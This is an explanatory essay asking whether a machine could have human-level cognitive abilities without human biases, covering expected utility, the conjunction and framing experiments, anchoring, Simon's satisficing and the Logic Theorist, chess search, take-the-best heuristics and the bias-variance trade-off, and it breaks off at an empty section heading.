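# Can a machine have human-level cognitive abilities without human-like irrationality? Bounded rationality and the design of intelligent agents

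## What the question asks

Human-level artificial intelligence usually means a machine that can do the broad range of mental work people do, such as proving a theorem, planning a journey or following a conversation. People who do these things well also make well-documented errors, such as misjudging simple probabilities, changing their choice when somebody rewords the options, and letting irrelevant numbers influence their estimates. The question is whether a machine could have the abilities without the errors. One possible answer is that it could not, because any thinker with limited time, memory and information has to take shortcuts, which sometimes fail. Researchers in several fields discuss that possibility under the name of bounded rationality, a term that the American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for reasonable choice by agents with limited information and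 powers of calculation.

Calling a judgement irrational presupposes a standard that it fails to meet. This literature mainly uses two standards, one for choices and one for beliefs.

### Expected utility and coherence

The standard for choices is expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates it with a gamble that loses €10 or wins €20, each with probability one half. Multiply each outcome by its probability and add: ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. A gamble with the same stakes but a two-thirds chance of losing comes to ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. Somebody who only wants money should take the first gamble. Utility is the general word for how much an outcome is worth to the chooser, which need not match its price in euros. For a gamble $P$ with outcomes $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the expected utility is

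$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i).$$

Why should anyone choose by this formula? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They derived it from conditions on preferences, the axioms of expected utility:

- Ordering: the agent can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons never run in a circle. Whoever ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as juice, ranks tea at least as high as juice.
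- Continuity (the "Archimedean" axiom): if Q lies between P and R in the ranking, some lottery between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: whoever prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and juice to a coin toss between coffee and juice.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all of these conditions chooses as though it were comparing expected utilities. A machine could therefore meet this standard without calculating expected utilities, and having the formula in its code would not guarantee that its choices met the standard.

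Not all the axioms are equally compelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of reason. It also points out that the axioms apply to preferences at one moment, so a person who wanted tea yesterday and wants coffee today has changed his mind without violating them.

The standard for beliefs is that they obey the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 70 per cent and no rain a probability of 50 per cent. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 120. This mistake can cost him money. If he treats his probabilities as fair prices, he will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it does not. He will then have spent €1.20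 to collect €1 whatever the weather. In what follows, "coherent" describes both beliefs that obey the laws of probability and preferences that obey the expected-utility axioms.

In economics, perfect rationality means always choosing the action with the highest expected utility given the evidence, with no allowance for the time and effort needed to work it out. This bothered the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders. He considered a person who has to bet on some remote digit of π. The digit follows from what the person already knows, so the theory would require them to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) report in their survey, *(Ir)rationality in AI*, that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has a separate name, calculative rationality, for a machine that would eventually return the best choice, but possibly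 too late to use it.

A standard for judging answers isn't necessarily a good guide to producing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arithmetic, where Giuseppe Peano's axioms define correct addition for children and adults alike, but nobody would teach a child to add by reciting them.

### How people depart from the standards

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the experiments that most people in this debate mean when they speak of human irrationality. They studied heuristics, which are procedures that save effort by ignoring some information or options and don't guarantee the best answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they described heuristics as economical and usually effective, but also as a source of systematic and predictable errors, which are called cognitive biases. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased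 in this sense because its error is predictable, unlike the errors of an imprecise scale that reads sometimes high and sometimes low.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who was single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85 per cent chose the second answer. It cannot be right, because if 4 in every 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most 4 in 100 are feminist bank tellers. Rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people instead answer the easier question of how closely Linda resembles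 the typical member of each group.

The students may have heard "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they made no error. The experimenters tried several ways to prevent that reading. They had 119 new students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives little reason to read it that way, and 82 per cent still rated the conjunction higher. When the plain statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent of 75 students made the error. When the question was which statement to bet on for $10, 56 per cent of 60 did. Statistical training helped on the rating scale, where 36 per cent of 64 graduate students with several statistics courses behind them made the error. But when the two statements were buried in a list of eight, 85 per cent of a group of doctoral students in decision science ranked them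 the wrong way round. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that mild financial incentives made the error significantly less common than in the original study. The 85 per cent is best read as the rate for one wording with nothing at stake.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 read the same story and chose between the same two programmes, but with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third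 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme.

Either choice is reasonable on its own, since both programmes save 200 people on average and a reasonable person may like or dislike the risk. Each student saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The inconsistency appears when the groups are compared, because if they were alike, at least half of these people would have switched programmes on a change of wording. David Mandel, another psychologist, later attributed this to ambiguous wording, arguing that a reader can take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". In *Exactly*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) reran the problem with more precise wording and still found the effect. FORRT's atlas of replications lists four for the 1981 paper, all successful, including one that tested the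 disease problem with both real and hypothetical diseases.

For their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. The participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. In this effect, called anchoring, people start from a number and adjust too little. The starting number can also come from a person's own partial calculation. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while the group that saw the same numbers in rising order gave 512.

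Anchoring is among the more robust findings in psychology, but the evidence for the wheel result is weaker. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a meta-analysis of 2,603 measured effects, finds a large average effect of 0.82 standard deviations, but the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number, such as the spin of a wheel. The analysis also finds smaller effects when people have an incentive to be accurate, whereas the 1974 paper reported that payments made no difference. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes the Many Labs project, which tested 13 effects in 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. Ten effects replicated consistently, and the three exceptions concerned prejudice and political attitudes. Klein and colleagues list both framing and anchoring among the 13 effects in their account of the data, so both were among the ten that replicated.

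### Being wrong and being irrational

A rational person can still make errors, and treating errors as proof of irrationality causes a good deal of confusion about machines. Suppose an urn holds 90 red balls and 10 black ones, and somebody bets on red at even odds. The bet is right even if the ball comes out black. Similarly, a forecaster with a faulty barometer may be wrong for a month while reasoning flawlessly from its readings.

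Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct answer. If Linda turns out to be a feminist bank teller, a student who bet $10 on that description wins, but only by luck. Betting on "bank teller" would have been better, because that bet also pays if she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Similarly, if the wheel had happened to stop near the true percentage of African countries in the UN, it would have pulled people's estimates towards the right answer, even though the spin gave them no evidence about it.

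Tversky and Kahneman noted that a researcher who studies vision can compare how large an object looks with how large it is. Probability judgments mostly can't be checked this way, because people with different knowledge may properly assign different probabilities to the same event. Probability theory instead constrains how one person's beliefs fit together. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance and dry weather 30 is as coherent as a colleague who says 20 and 80, even though at least one of them is badly informed.

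### What counts as human-level

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" does not define anything. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) His first reason is that there is no single human level. People's abilities differ with upbringing, culture, schooling and the tools they have, and nobody has settled which tasks should count, how to combine the scores, or how much time and equipment people and machines may each use. His second reason is that people are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. They fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine, and they find everyday conversation easy only because they grew up surrounded by it.

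Both points are fair, and nobody can prove theorems about "human-level" machines until somebody fixes the tasks and the budget. But the comparison can still be useful, just as a teacher can say that a pupil reads at an adult level without a formal theory of adults. A workable standard is performance at least equal to a competent person's across the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Its boundaries are vague, and the term "competent person" leaves some choices unstated.

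The words "at least" matter because if human-level meant answering as people do, a machine would have to fail the Linda problem to qualify, and the answer to the title question would be no by definition. This ambiguity exists in the field. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that researchers have used "rational" to mean deciding as a human would, reaching the best outcome, or reaching a good outcome as fast as possible. The "at least" standard allows a machine to do better than people on any task. Whether it could do better on the Linda problem while keeping up with people everywhere else remains an open question.

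### Three questions in one

"Without human-like irrationality" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question. It helps to ask three questions separately.

1. Could a broadly able machine be infallible, in the sense that it never gives a false answer? An infallible machine may still decline to answer. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, thought that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.
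2. Could it be coherent, with beliefs that obey the probability laws and preferences that obey the expected-utility axioms?
3. Could it lack the particular biases that people have, such as the conjunction fallacy, framing and anchoring?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply answering yes to the others. The forecaster with the broken barometer is coherent but far from infallible. A machine that asserted only what it had proved would never give a false answer, but it might still choose in circles, taking tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea.

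Incoherence and human bias can each occur without the other. Suppose a program estimates every probability from a fresh random sample of past cases. It estimates a 62 per cent chance of rain from one sample and a 41 per cent chance of no rain from the next. These add up to 103 per cent, so the program is incoherent, but no stereotype, wording or stray number misled it. A coherent machine could still share the human bias of overconfidence, because beliefs can obey every law of probability and still include ranges that are too narrow. *Judgment under Uncertainty* reviews studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 times in 100, but the true value fell outside about 30 per cent of the time.

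Three answers to the title question recur in the literature. Simon argues that any agent with limited information and computing power, human or machine, must rely on heuristics, such as settling for an option that is good enough, and will therefore sometimes make mistakes. A second view is that human errors are accidents of how people came to be the way they are, and that a designer can leave them out of a machine. A third view is that a machine would also make errors, but that these would follow from its own limits. On this view, designers should aim for bounded optimality, meaning the program that performs best in the machine's environment among those the machine can run.

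## Simon's view: limited agents must use heuristics

Simon had studied how organisations make decisions, and he thought economists were describing a chooser who could not exist. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he pointed out that maximising expected utility requires a chooser to foresee every possible outcome of every option and give each one a value and a probability. He found no evidence that people do these calculations, or could do them, when a choice is at all complex.

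Simon treats limits on computation like limits on running speed, as constraints on what an organism can do. An agent that takes a shortcut because it can't do the full calculation is therefore not reasoning badly. *Satisficing*, a survey of the research that followed (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), quotes his later summary: "Bounded rationality is not irrationality." But Simon accepts that organisms may use worse approximations than their computing power permits, so a designer may be able to improve on them.

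### The 1955 model

Simon's model separates the options that exist from the smaller set that the agent considers. Hundreds of employers might hire a woman looking for a job, for example, but she considers only a dozen. In the simplest version of the model, she values an outcome at 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't, rather than scoring each job on a fine scale. The line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is her aspiration level, a term that Simon took from psychology.

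She first decides which outcomes would satisfy her, then looks for a job whose possible outcomes are all in that group. This saves a lot of work because she needs detailed information only about the jobs that look promising. She examines these one at a time and takes the first that passes. She has no reason to keep looking after that, because she rates outcomes only as unsatisfactory (0) or satisfactory (1), so no other job could score higher.

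If no job passes, she can lower her aspiration level or look for more jobs. If good jobs turn out to be easy to find, her aspiration level rises. Simon thought that more persistent agents rely more on widening the search. He also gave students and friends a problem with an option that promised either a very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he allowed, and tried to invent safer ones. Simon rightly calls this test "crude empiricism".

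In 1956 he gave this way of choosing the name "satisficing".

Real jobs differ in salary, climate and pleasantness, and she may have no common scale for these. In the model, she can set a separate minimum for each, without deciding how much sunshine is worth €1,000 a year. She may therefore leave many pairs of jobs unranked, in which case her preferences fail the ordering condition among the expected-utility axioms. If two jobs both meet her minimums, she takes whichever she happens to examine first, even if the other is better in every respect. Looking further would take time, and she can't know what she would find, though her choice looks like a mistake to somebody who can see both jobs.

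### Selling a house

Simon gives the example of a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 then both count as satisfactory, although any sane seller prefers $25,000. Simon has two main replies to this objection. First, offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before he sees the next, so he may never choose between the two. Second, if extra money matters less and less to him, a scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may approximate his real preferences well enough.

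An appendix to the paper works out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely each offer is. Each day's acceptance price should equal what he can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day. Write $y$ for the day's offer, $d_i$ for the acceptance price on day $i$, and $v_i$ for what he can expect at the start of that day. Then

$$d_i = v_{i+1}, \qquad v_i = P(y > d_i)\,E[y \mid y > d_i] + P(y \le d_i)\,v_{i+1}.$$

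Suppose he gets one offer a day for five days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. Waiting costs him nothing, and he must take whatever comes on day five. He can expect $15,000 that day, so on day four he should accept anything above $15,000. He then has an even chance of selling on day four, at an average of $17,500, and an even chance of waiting for an expected $15,000. The average of these is $16,250, so that is the minimum he should accept on day three. The same reasoning gives minimums of $16,953 for day two and $17,417 for day one. Using these minimums, he gets $17,751 on average.

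Simon points out that this seller needs almost complete information about the offers he will get on all later days. Simon expects a seller without that information to start high, watch the offers and adjust. The table compares the calculating seller with two others, one who starts at $18,000 and comes down by $2,000 a day, and one who holds out for $15,000 until the last day. It gives their average selling prices in the market that the calculating seller expected and in a weaker one.

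| Rule | Offers of $10,000–20,000 | Offers of $8,000–16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best prices for a $10,000–20,000 market | $17,751 | $12,438 |
| Start at $18,000 and cut by $2,000 a day | $17,490 | $13,500 |
| Hold out for $15,000 | $17,344 | $13,448 |

The simple rules earn a few hundred dollars less than the calculation when its information is correct, and about a thousand dollars more when it isn't. A seller who knew the market was weak could recalculate and get $14,201, so the calculation fails here only because it uses the wrong information. A computer that did the calculation instantly would still have this problem.

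### Where the aspiration level comes from

Critics object that satisficing does not explain its most important number, the seller's aspiration level. In the stronger market, holding out for $17,000 brings in $17,660 on average, which is close to the maximum, while holding out for $19,500 brings in $15,881. A theory that allows any aspiration level can explain almost any sale after the fact. If the seller picks the best possible level, it is hard to see how he differs from the maximiser whom Simon wanted to replace.

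Simon grants that an agent may set its aspiration level by a rational process, and that if the agent knew the cost of further search, one could work out how persistent it ought to be. But he replies that the agent usually doesn't know this cost. A seller needs far more information to work out the best acceptance price than to use one, so a seller who lacks that information has to set his price in some cruder way.

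Artinger and colleagues describe cases in which researchers have filled the gap. One is the secretary problem, where an employer interviews applicants in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the single best one. Mathematicians have shown that with 100 applicants, her best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37 and then take the first who is better than all of them. This succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. The best of the first 37 sets her aspiration level, so the optimal strategy here is a form of satisficing.

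Researchers can measure aspiration levels in choices where nobody knows the probabilities. Artinger and Gigerenzer did this with used-car dealers who advertise online. Nearly all the dealers start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a fixed amount, until the car sells. A standard economic model that assumes sellers are in equilibrium fits the average and spread of prices, but unlike this simple rule, it doesn't predict how a dealer changes the price of a particular car. The rule also explains why a dealer may offer two nearly identical cars at different prices when one has been on the lot longer. Dealers with more competition nearby wait less time before cutting prices, as one would expect if they had adapted the rule to their market, though another rule might earn them more.

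I find the objection damaging to satisficing as a complete theory of choice, but much less so to the claim that agents use it.

### An organism that only needs food

In a companion paper of 1956, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon asked how little an organism could get by with. His imaginary creature wanders along branching paths, with food at a few of the junctions. It explores at random until it sees food, then goes there and eats. Let $p$ be the share of junctions that have food, $d$ the number of paths leading on from each junction, $v$ the number of moves it can see ahead and $H$ the number of moves it can make on a full stomach. Each move brings about $d^v$ new junctions into view, and it must spot food while it still has $v$ moves left to reach it. The probability that it starves before its next meal is therefore about

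$$(1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^v}.$$

In one example, food is at 1 junction in 1,000, three paths lead on from each junction, and the creature can see four moves ahead and go 84 moves without eating. It sees 80 × 81 = 6,480 junctions before it is too late to reach food, and starves about 1 time in 650. If it could see one move further, it would starve about 1 time in 220 million.

This creature has no utility function. If it also needs water, it can look for whichever is closer to running out, without deciding how much water a meal is worth. Its success depends heavily on its environment. If food is ten times scarcer, the original creature is slightly more likely to starve than to survive. Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of the agent. In the model, a very simple rule can be enough for survival where food is plentiful,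 but survival is a low standard, and a creature with competitors might need a better rule.

### From people to programs

Simon had machines in mind from the start. He wrote in the 1955 paper that if an intelligence test were split by ability, a computer would score as a genius on some parts where a person would score as a moron, and vice versa. He hoped that studying approximate rationality would help designers with the abilities computers lacked.

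He tried this with Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw, both at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace the program's method partly to Simon's work on satisficing and partly to the mathematician George Pólya, who taught Newell and wrote about heuristics for solving mathematical problems. In a letter to them, Simon contrasted this method with the early work of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two other founders of artificial intelligence, who had modelled thinking on formal logic.

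One of the easier theorems is $(p \supset \sim p) \supset \sim p$, which means that a statement is false if it implies its own negation. The program has an axiom, $(p \lor p) \supset p$, where $\lor$ means "or". Substituting $\sim p$ for $p$ gives $(\sim p \lor \sim p) \supset \sim p$. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so this formula is the theorem. When substitution fails, the program works backwards. To prove that $p$ implies $r$, it can look for a known theorem that $p$ implies some $q$, and try to prove that $q$ implies $r$. These subproblems multiply quickly, so the program has to give up at some point. It stops at the first proof it finds, as a satisficer would.

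The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. It also found a shorter proof of a later theorem than the one in the book, and Simon showed it to Russell, who was delighted. In *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) report rerunning two versions of the program. The first, from 1956, had only been run by hand, with Simon's wife, children and graduate students acting as its parts. After Moews repaired it, it proved 40 of the 52. The second, from 1963, gave 33 correct proofs and two doubtful ones. In these runs, as in the original experiment, the program could use every earlier theorem, including those it had failed to prove, so proving 38 of the 52 doesn't mean that it could have built up the chapter by itself.

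Newell, Shaw and Simon explained that their program could never prove the theorem $p \lor \sim\sim\sim p$, even though it is true. The heuristics only guided the program's search, while strict rules of inference determined what counted as a proof. As long as those rules were sound, a bad guess could make the program miss a proof but could not make it assert a falsehood. The 1963 version did print a proof of this theorem, but it used a rule of inference that is not valid in general. This was a programming error, unrelated to saving effort. A machine can therefore rely on heuristics and still be infallible, provided that it can check its answers and may decline to give one.

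The Logic Theorist did not need heuristics to prove these theorems. None of the 52 contains more than three variables, so anyone can check whether one is true by writing out at most eight combinations of true and false. Within a few years, the logician Hao Wang had a program that proved all of the book's theorems of this kind in minutes by a systematic procedure. But the number of combinations doubles with each new variable, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ of them. Although the Logic Theorist showed that a machine could find proofs with heuristics, the argument that a machine must use them depends on much larger problems.

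Newell and Simon made that argument in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. Their heuristic search hypothesis holds that a system working with symbols solves problems by generating possible solutions and changing them step by step until one fits. The possibilities multiply exponentially, so Newell and Simon thought the main job of intelligence was to keep the search small. They meant this to apply to people and computers alike. When the mathematician Richard Bellman complained about Simon's talk of machines that "think, learn and create", Simon and Newell replied that they used these words in exactly the same sense as for humans.

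### Chess

Chess is a better test of the argument because nobody can work out the whole game. Every position is won, drawn or lost, and unlimited computing power would reveal which. But Artinger and colleagues put the number of possible games at about 10¹²⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Simon estimated that looking just eight moves ahead for each side from the middle of a game involves about 10²⁴ lines of play. A machine that examined a billion lines a second would take about 32 million years to get through them.

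Simon's chess player looks for a good move instead of the best one. White picks a move that would lead to a clearly won position if Black gave a certain reply. White then checks Black's other replies and drops the move if one of them spoils the plan. Simon worked through two positions in roughly this way and cut the 10²⁴ lines to fewer than 100, which is like considering 1.3 moves at each turn instead of about 32. He reports how much work the method saved but not how often it missed a better move, and two positions are weak evidence that it plays well.

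Limited agents can sometimes save an enormous amount of work without accepting any errors. Today's chess programs examine vastly more positions than any person could, and they beat the best human players partly because they use a shortcut of this kind, called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose White has already found a move that guarantees a draw. Once White finds that Black has a winning reply to another move, White can reject that move without checking Black's other replies, because they can't make it any better for White. If the program happens to examine moves in the ideal order, it needs to look at only about $2\sqrt{N}$ of $N$ lines. That reduces 10²⁴ lines to about 2 × 10¹², so the machine that needed 32 million years would finish in about half an hour, with exactly the same answer.

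The same shortcut applied to 10¹²⁰ games would still leave about 10⁶⁰. So chess programs search only to a certain depth and then estimate who is ahead, and they skip many unpromising lines without proving they are bad. Both methods are heuristics, and both sometimes fail. A program can play perfectly only when seven or fewer pieces remain, because it can then look up the correct result in a complete table.

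Chess programs therefore support Simon's general claim that a machine facing a large enough problem has to rely on methods that can fail. But they count against his more specific proposal to sort positions into a few classes, which he recommended because it needs much less subtle judgement than scoring them on a continuous scale. Strong programs score positions on a fine scale and pick the move with the highest score instead of stopping at the first good one. They also show that a machine can reduce its errors far below the level people would notice, even though it can't eliminate them.

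### When ignoring information improves a prediction

The argument so far has been that agents need heuristics because they have too little time, memory or information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues make the stronger claim that a simple rule can beat a complicated one even when the agent has the resources to use the complicated one. They call a strategy ecologically rational to the degree that it suits its environment, and they measure this by results such as profits or correct predictions. On this view, using a heuristic that works well in its environment is not an error, even if it violates an axiom.

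Artinger and colleagues distinguish situations where the chooser knows all the outcomes and their probabilities, as in a lottery, from those where the chooser can't list everything that might happen, as in planning a picnic. They accept expected utility as the standard for the first kind. Savage himself gave the picnic example and thought his expected utility theory should not be applied to it. Where nobody can calculate the best choice, Artinger and colleagues propose comparing strategies to see which does best on new cases. They fault Tversky and Kahneman for keeping expected utility as the standard and attributing every departure from it to a flaw in the mind.

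The best-known rule from this school is take-the-best. Someone using it to guess which of two cities has more inhabitants goes through a list of clues, ordered by how often each has been right in the past when it told two cities apart. The first clue might be whether a city is the national capital, the second whether it has a team in the top football league, and the third whether it has a university. If one of the cities is the capital, the person chooses it and stops. If neither is, they check the football clue, and so on down the list. They choose by the first clue that separates the cities, even if every later clue points to the other city.

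A rule like this fits badly with the expected-utility axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects it with preferences that violate the continuity axiom, because the first clue counts for infinitely more than the second. A similar rule saves effort by ignoring small differences on the first attribute and moving to the next, but it can even make a person's choices circular, and so incoherent. Suppose someone prefers the job with the higher salary, unless the difference is below €1,000, in which case he prefers the shorter commute. Job A pays €30,000 with a commute of 20 minutes, B pays €30,800 with 40 minutes, and C pays €31,600 with 60 minutes. He takes A over B and B over C, but C over A.

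Why would anyone expect such a rule to predict well? Statisticians have an answer, which begins by splitting the error of a prediction into parts. Let the outcome be $y = f + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true value for a given case and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A method learns from a random sample of past cases and predicts $g$, which would have been different with another sample. Let $\bar{g}$ be its average prediction over all the samples it might have drawn. Then

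$$y - g = \varepsilon + (f - \bar{g}) + (\bar{g} - g).$$

Square both sides and take the average. The products of different terms vanish, because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of the sample, $f - \bar{g}$ is a constant, and $\bar{g} - g$ averages to zero. This leaves

$$E[(y-g)^2] = \sigma^2 + (f-\bar{g})^2 + E[(g-\bar{g})^2].$$

The first term is noise that no method can remove. The second is the square of the bias, where bias is how far the method's predictions are off on average. The third is the variance, or how much its predictions vary from sample to sample. Bias in this sense is a property of an estimation method and need not involve any mistake in reasoning.

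Suppose a café sells an average of 53 lunches a day, with a variance of 100. One owner always predicts 50. His bias is 3 and his predictions have zero variance, so his expected squared error, apart from the noise, is 9. Another owner predicts the average of the days she has seen so far. Her predictions have no bias, but after four days their variance is 100/4 = 25, so she does worse than the owner who ignores the data. Her expected error falls below his once she has seen 12 days, and after 25 days it is 100/25 = 4.

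The trade-off in this example does not depend on how fast either owner can calculate, so a machine with unlimited computing power and four days of sales data would face it too.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best in this way in 1999, on twenty real data sets on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. They compared it with multiple regression, which weights every clue and adds up the results. Each method learned from half of the data and predicted the other half. Multiple regression fitted the first half better, but take-the-best made more correct choices on the second half, by a few percentage points on average.

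Simple rules generally do worse than flexible methods once data are plentiful because, as the formula shows, more data reduce the variance of a flexible method but not the bias of a rigid one. An exception is when the correct weights for four yes-or-no clues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each clue then outweighs all the later ones combined, so take-the-best always agrees with the correct weighted sum. Ignoring the later clues puts it at no disadvantage, however much data a flexible method has. But when many clues matter about equally, take-the-best ignores information that a machine with enough data could use.

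A more serious problem is that ordinary regression is a weak benchmark when data are scarce. Statisticians have versions of regression that shrink the weights to reduce variance. Paula Parpart and colleagues showed in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018) that take-the-best and a similar simple rule are extreme cases of such methods. They found that methods in between, which use all the clues but give some less weight, usually predicted best. So a fast machine with little data would have good reason not to trust everything in its sample, but it could give weak clues a small weight, whereas take-the-best ignores them.

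## The view that a machine could be free of human irrationality

Simon's argument implies that a limited agent will sometimes fail, but not that it will fail in the ways people do. Many human errors save hardly any effort. Someone who hears that 200 of 600 people will be saved needs one subtraction to see that 400 will die. Someone who has rated the probabilities of "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" needs one comparison to check that the second is not higher. A programmer could add both steps with almost no extra computation, so at least some human irrationality looks more like a design fault than a result of limited computing power.

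### Errors that a designer could leave out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, argued in 2008 that human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. People resemble each other because of how evolution works in species that reproduce sexually. If a mental mechanism needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only about one child in a thousand would inherit all ten. Complicated mechanisms can therefore evolve only from genes that nearly everyone already has. As a result, people share one basic brain design, including its faults, but an engineer building a machine doesn't have to start from that design.

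Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, thinks an AI designed from scratch might never have human biases, whereas a digital copy of a human brain would inherit them and have to edit them out. He traces some biases to social life, where people who believe they will succeed attract allies more easily, so evolution may have favoured overconfidence over accuracy. Other biases come from assumptions that used to be safe. Our ancestors rarely had to predict minds very different from their own, and people still tend to imagine that gods and computers think like humans, even after an experimenter has told them not to.

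Sotala traces another group of biases to limited computing power. For example, when asked how much a company will grow in the next five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. He notes that people who do well on intelligence tests are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it all along. He takes this as a sign that a shortage of computing power causes at least some human errors. If so, a machine with no more computing power than a brain might make these errors too, whoever designed it.

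The social explanation does not rule out overconfidence in machines either. A machine has no ancestors who needed allies, but a company that rewards its sales software for convincing customers could end up selecting for overconfidence, as evolution may have done in humans.

A bigger problem is that the argument infers what engineers can build from what is possible. Some possible chess programs play perfectly, but nobody knows how to write one that would fit on a real computer. Similarly, able and unbiased minds may be possible even if engineers can't find or run them. Sotala acknowledges that most of the advantages he lists depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, and that intelligence may be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. Engineers train today's most capable systems on enormous amounts of data, much of it produced by people, so they can't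 leave out an error simply by not programming it.

### Intelligent people who make the same errors

Even among people, greater cognitive ability may not mean less bias. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008) report seven studies in which many biases had no correlation with ability, including the conjunction fallacy, framing effects and anchoring. They measured ability by students' scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. In *What intelligence tests miss*, an article for the British Psychological Society, they describe myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence from one's own point of view, as virtually independent of intelligence.

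Other errors do have some connection with ability. The same article puts the correlation between intelligence and performance on several other reasoning tasks at 0.20 to 0.35, where 0 means that two things are unrelated and 1 means that they rise together exactly. In *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, Stanovich and West (1998) ran two experiments with over 900 participants to study whether people consider how likely the evidence would be if their hypothesis were false. A medical test that comes out positive for 90 per cent of sick people, for instance, is worthless if it also comes out positive for 90 per cent of healthy people. Participants who saw that this second figure mattered, and used it properly, scored higher on tests of cognitive ability.

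The results also depend on how many versions of a question each participant sees. The near-zero correlations for framing, anchoring and the conjunction fallacy come from studies that showed each participant only one. In another study, Stanovich and West showed 150 students both statements about Linda. The 29 who avoided the conjunction fallacy had SAT scores averaging 82 points higher than the 121 who committed it, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Ability seems to help people correct an error when the problem prompts them to check for one, but to help much less when they have to think of checking themselves.

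Critics can point out that students are an unusually uniform group, which lowers correlations. If the participants' SAT scores spread only 0.6 times as widely as those of the whole population, the standard correction raises a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.46 but leaves a correlation of zero unchanged. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people a range of tests for both. Some, but not all, of the rationality tests reflected a common ability. Its correlation with general intelligence was 0.54, so the two shared about 29 per cent of their variation (0.54² ≈ 0.29).

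Even a correlation of zero between ability and bias would not show that a mind could have the ability without the bias. Nearly everybody has two lungs, so the number of lungs a person has is almost useless for predicting how fast they run, but nobody can run without lungs. Similarly, if every human mind judges probability partly by resemblance, we can't learn from differences between people whether a mind could do without it. If the most able students are as susceptible to framing as everyone else, making a machine more able won't necessarily make it less biased, and somebody would have to remove the bias deliberately.

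### Simple formulas that beat experts

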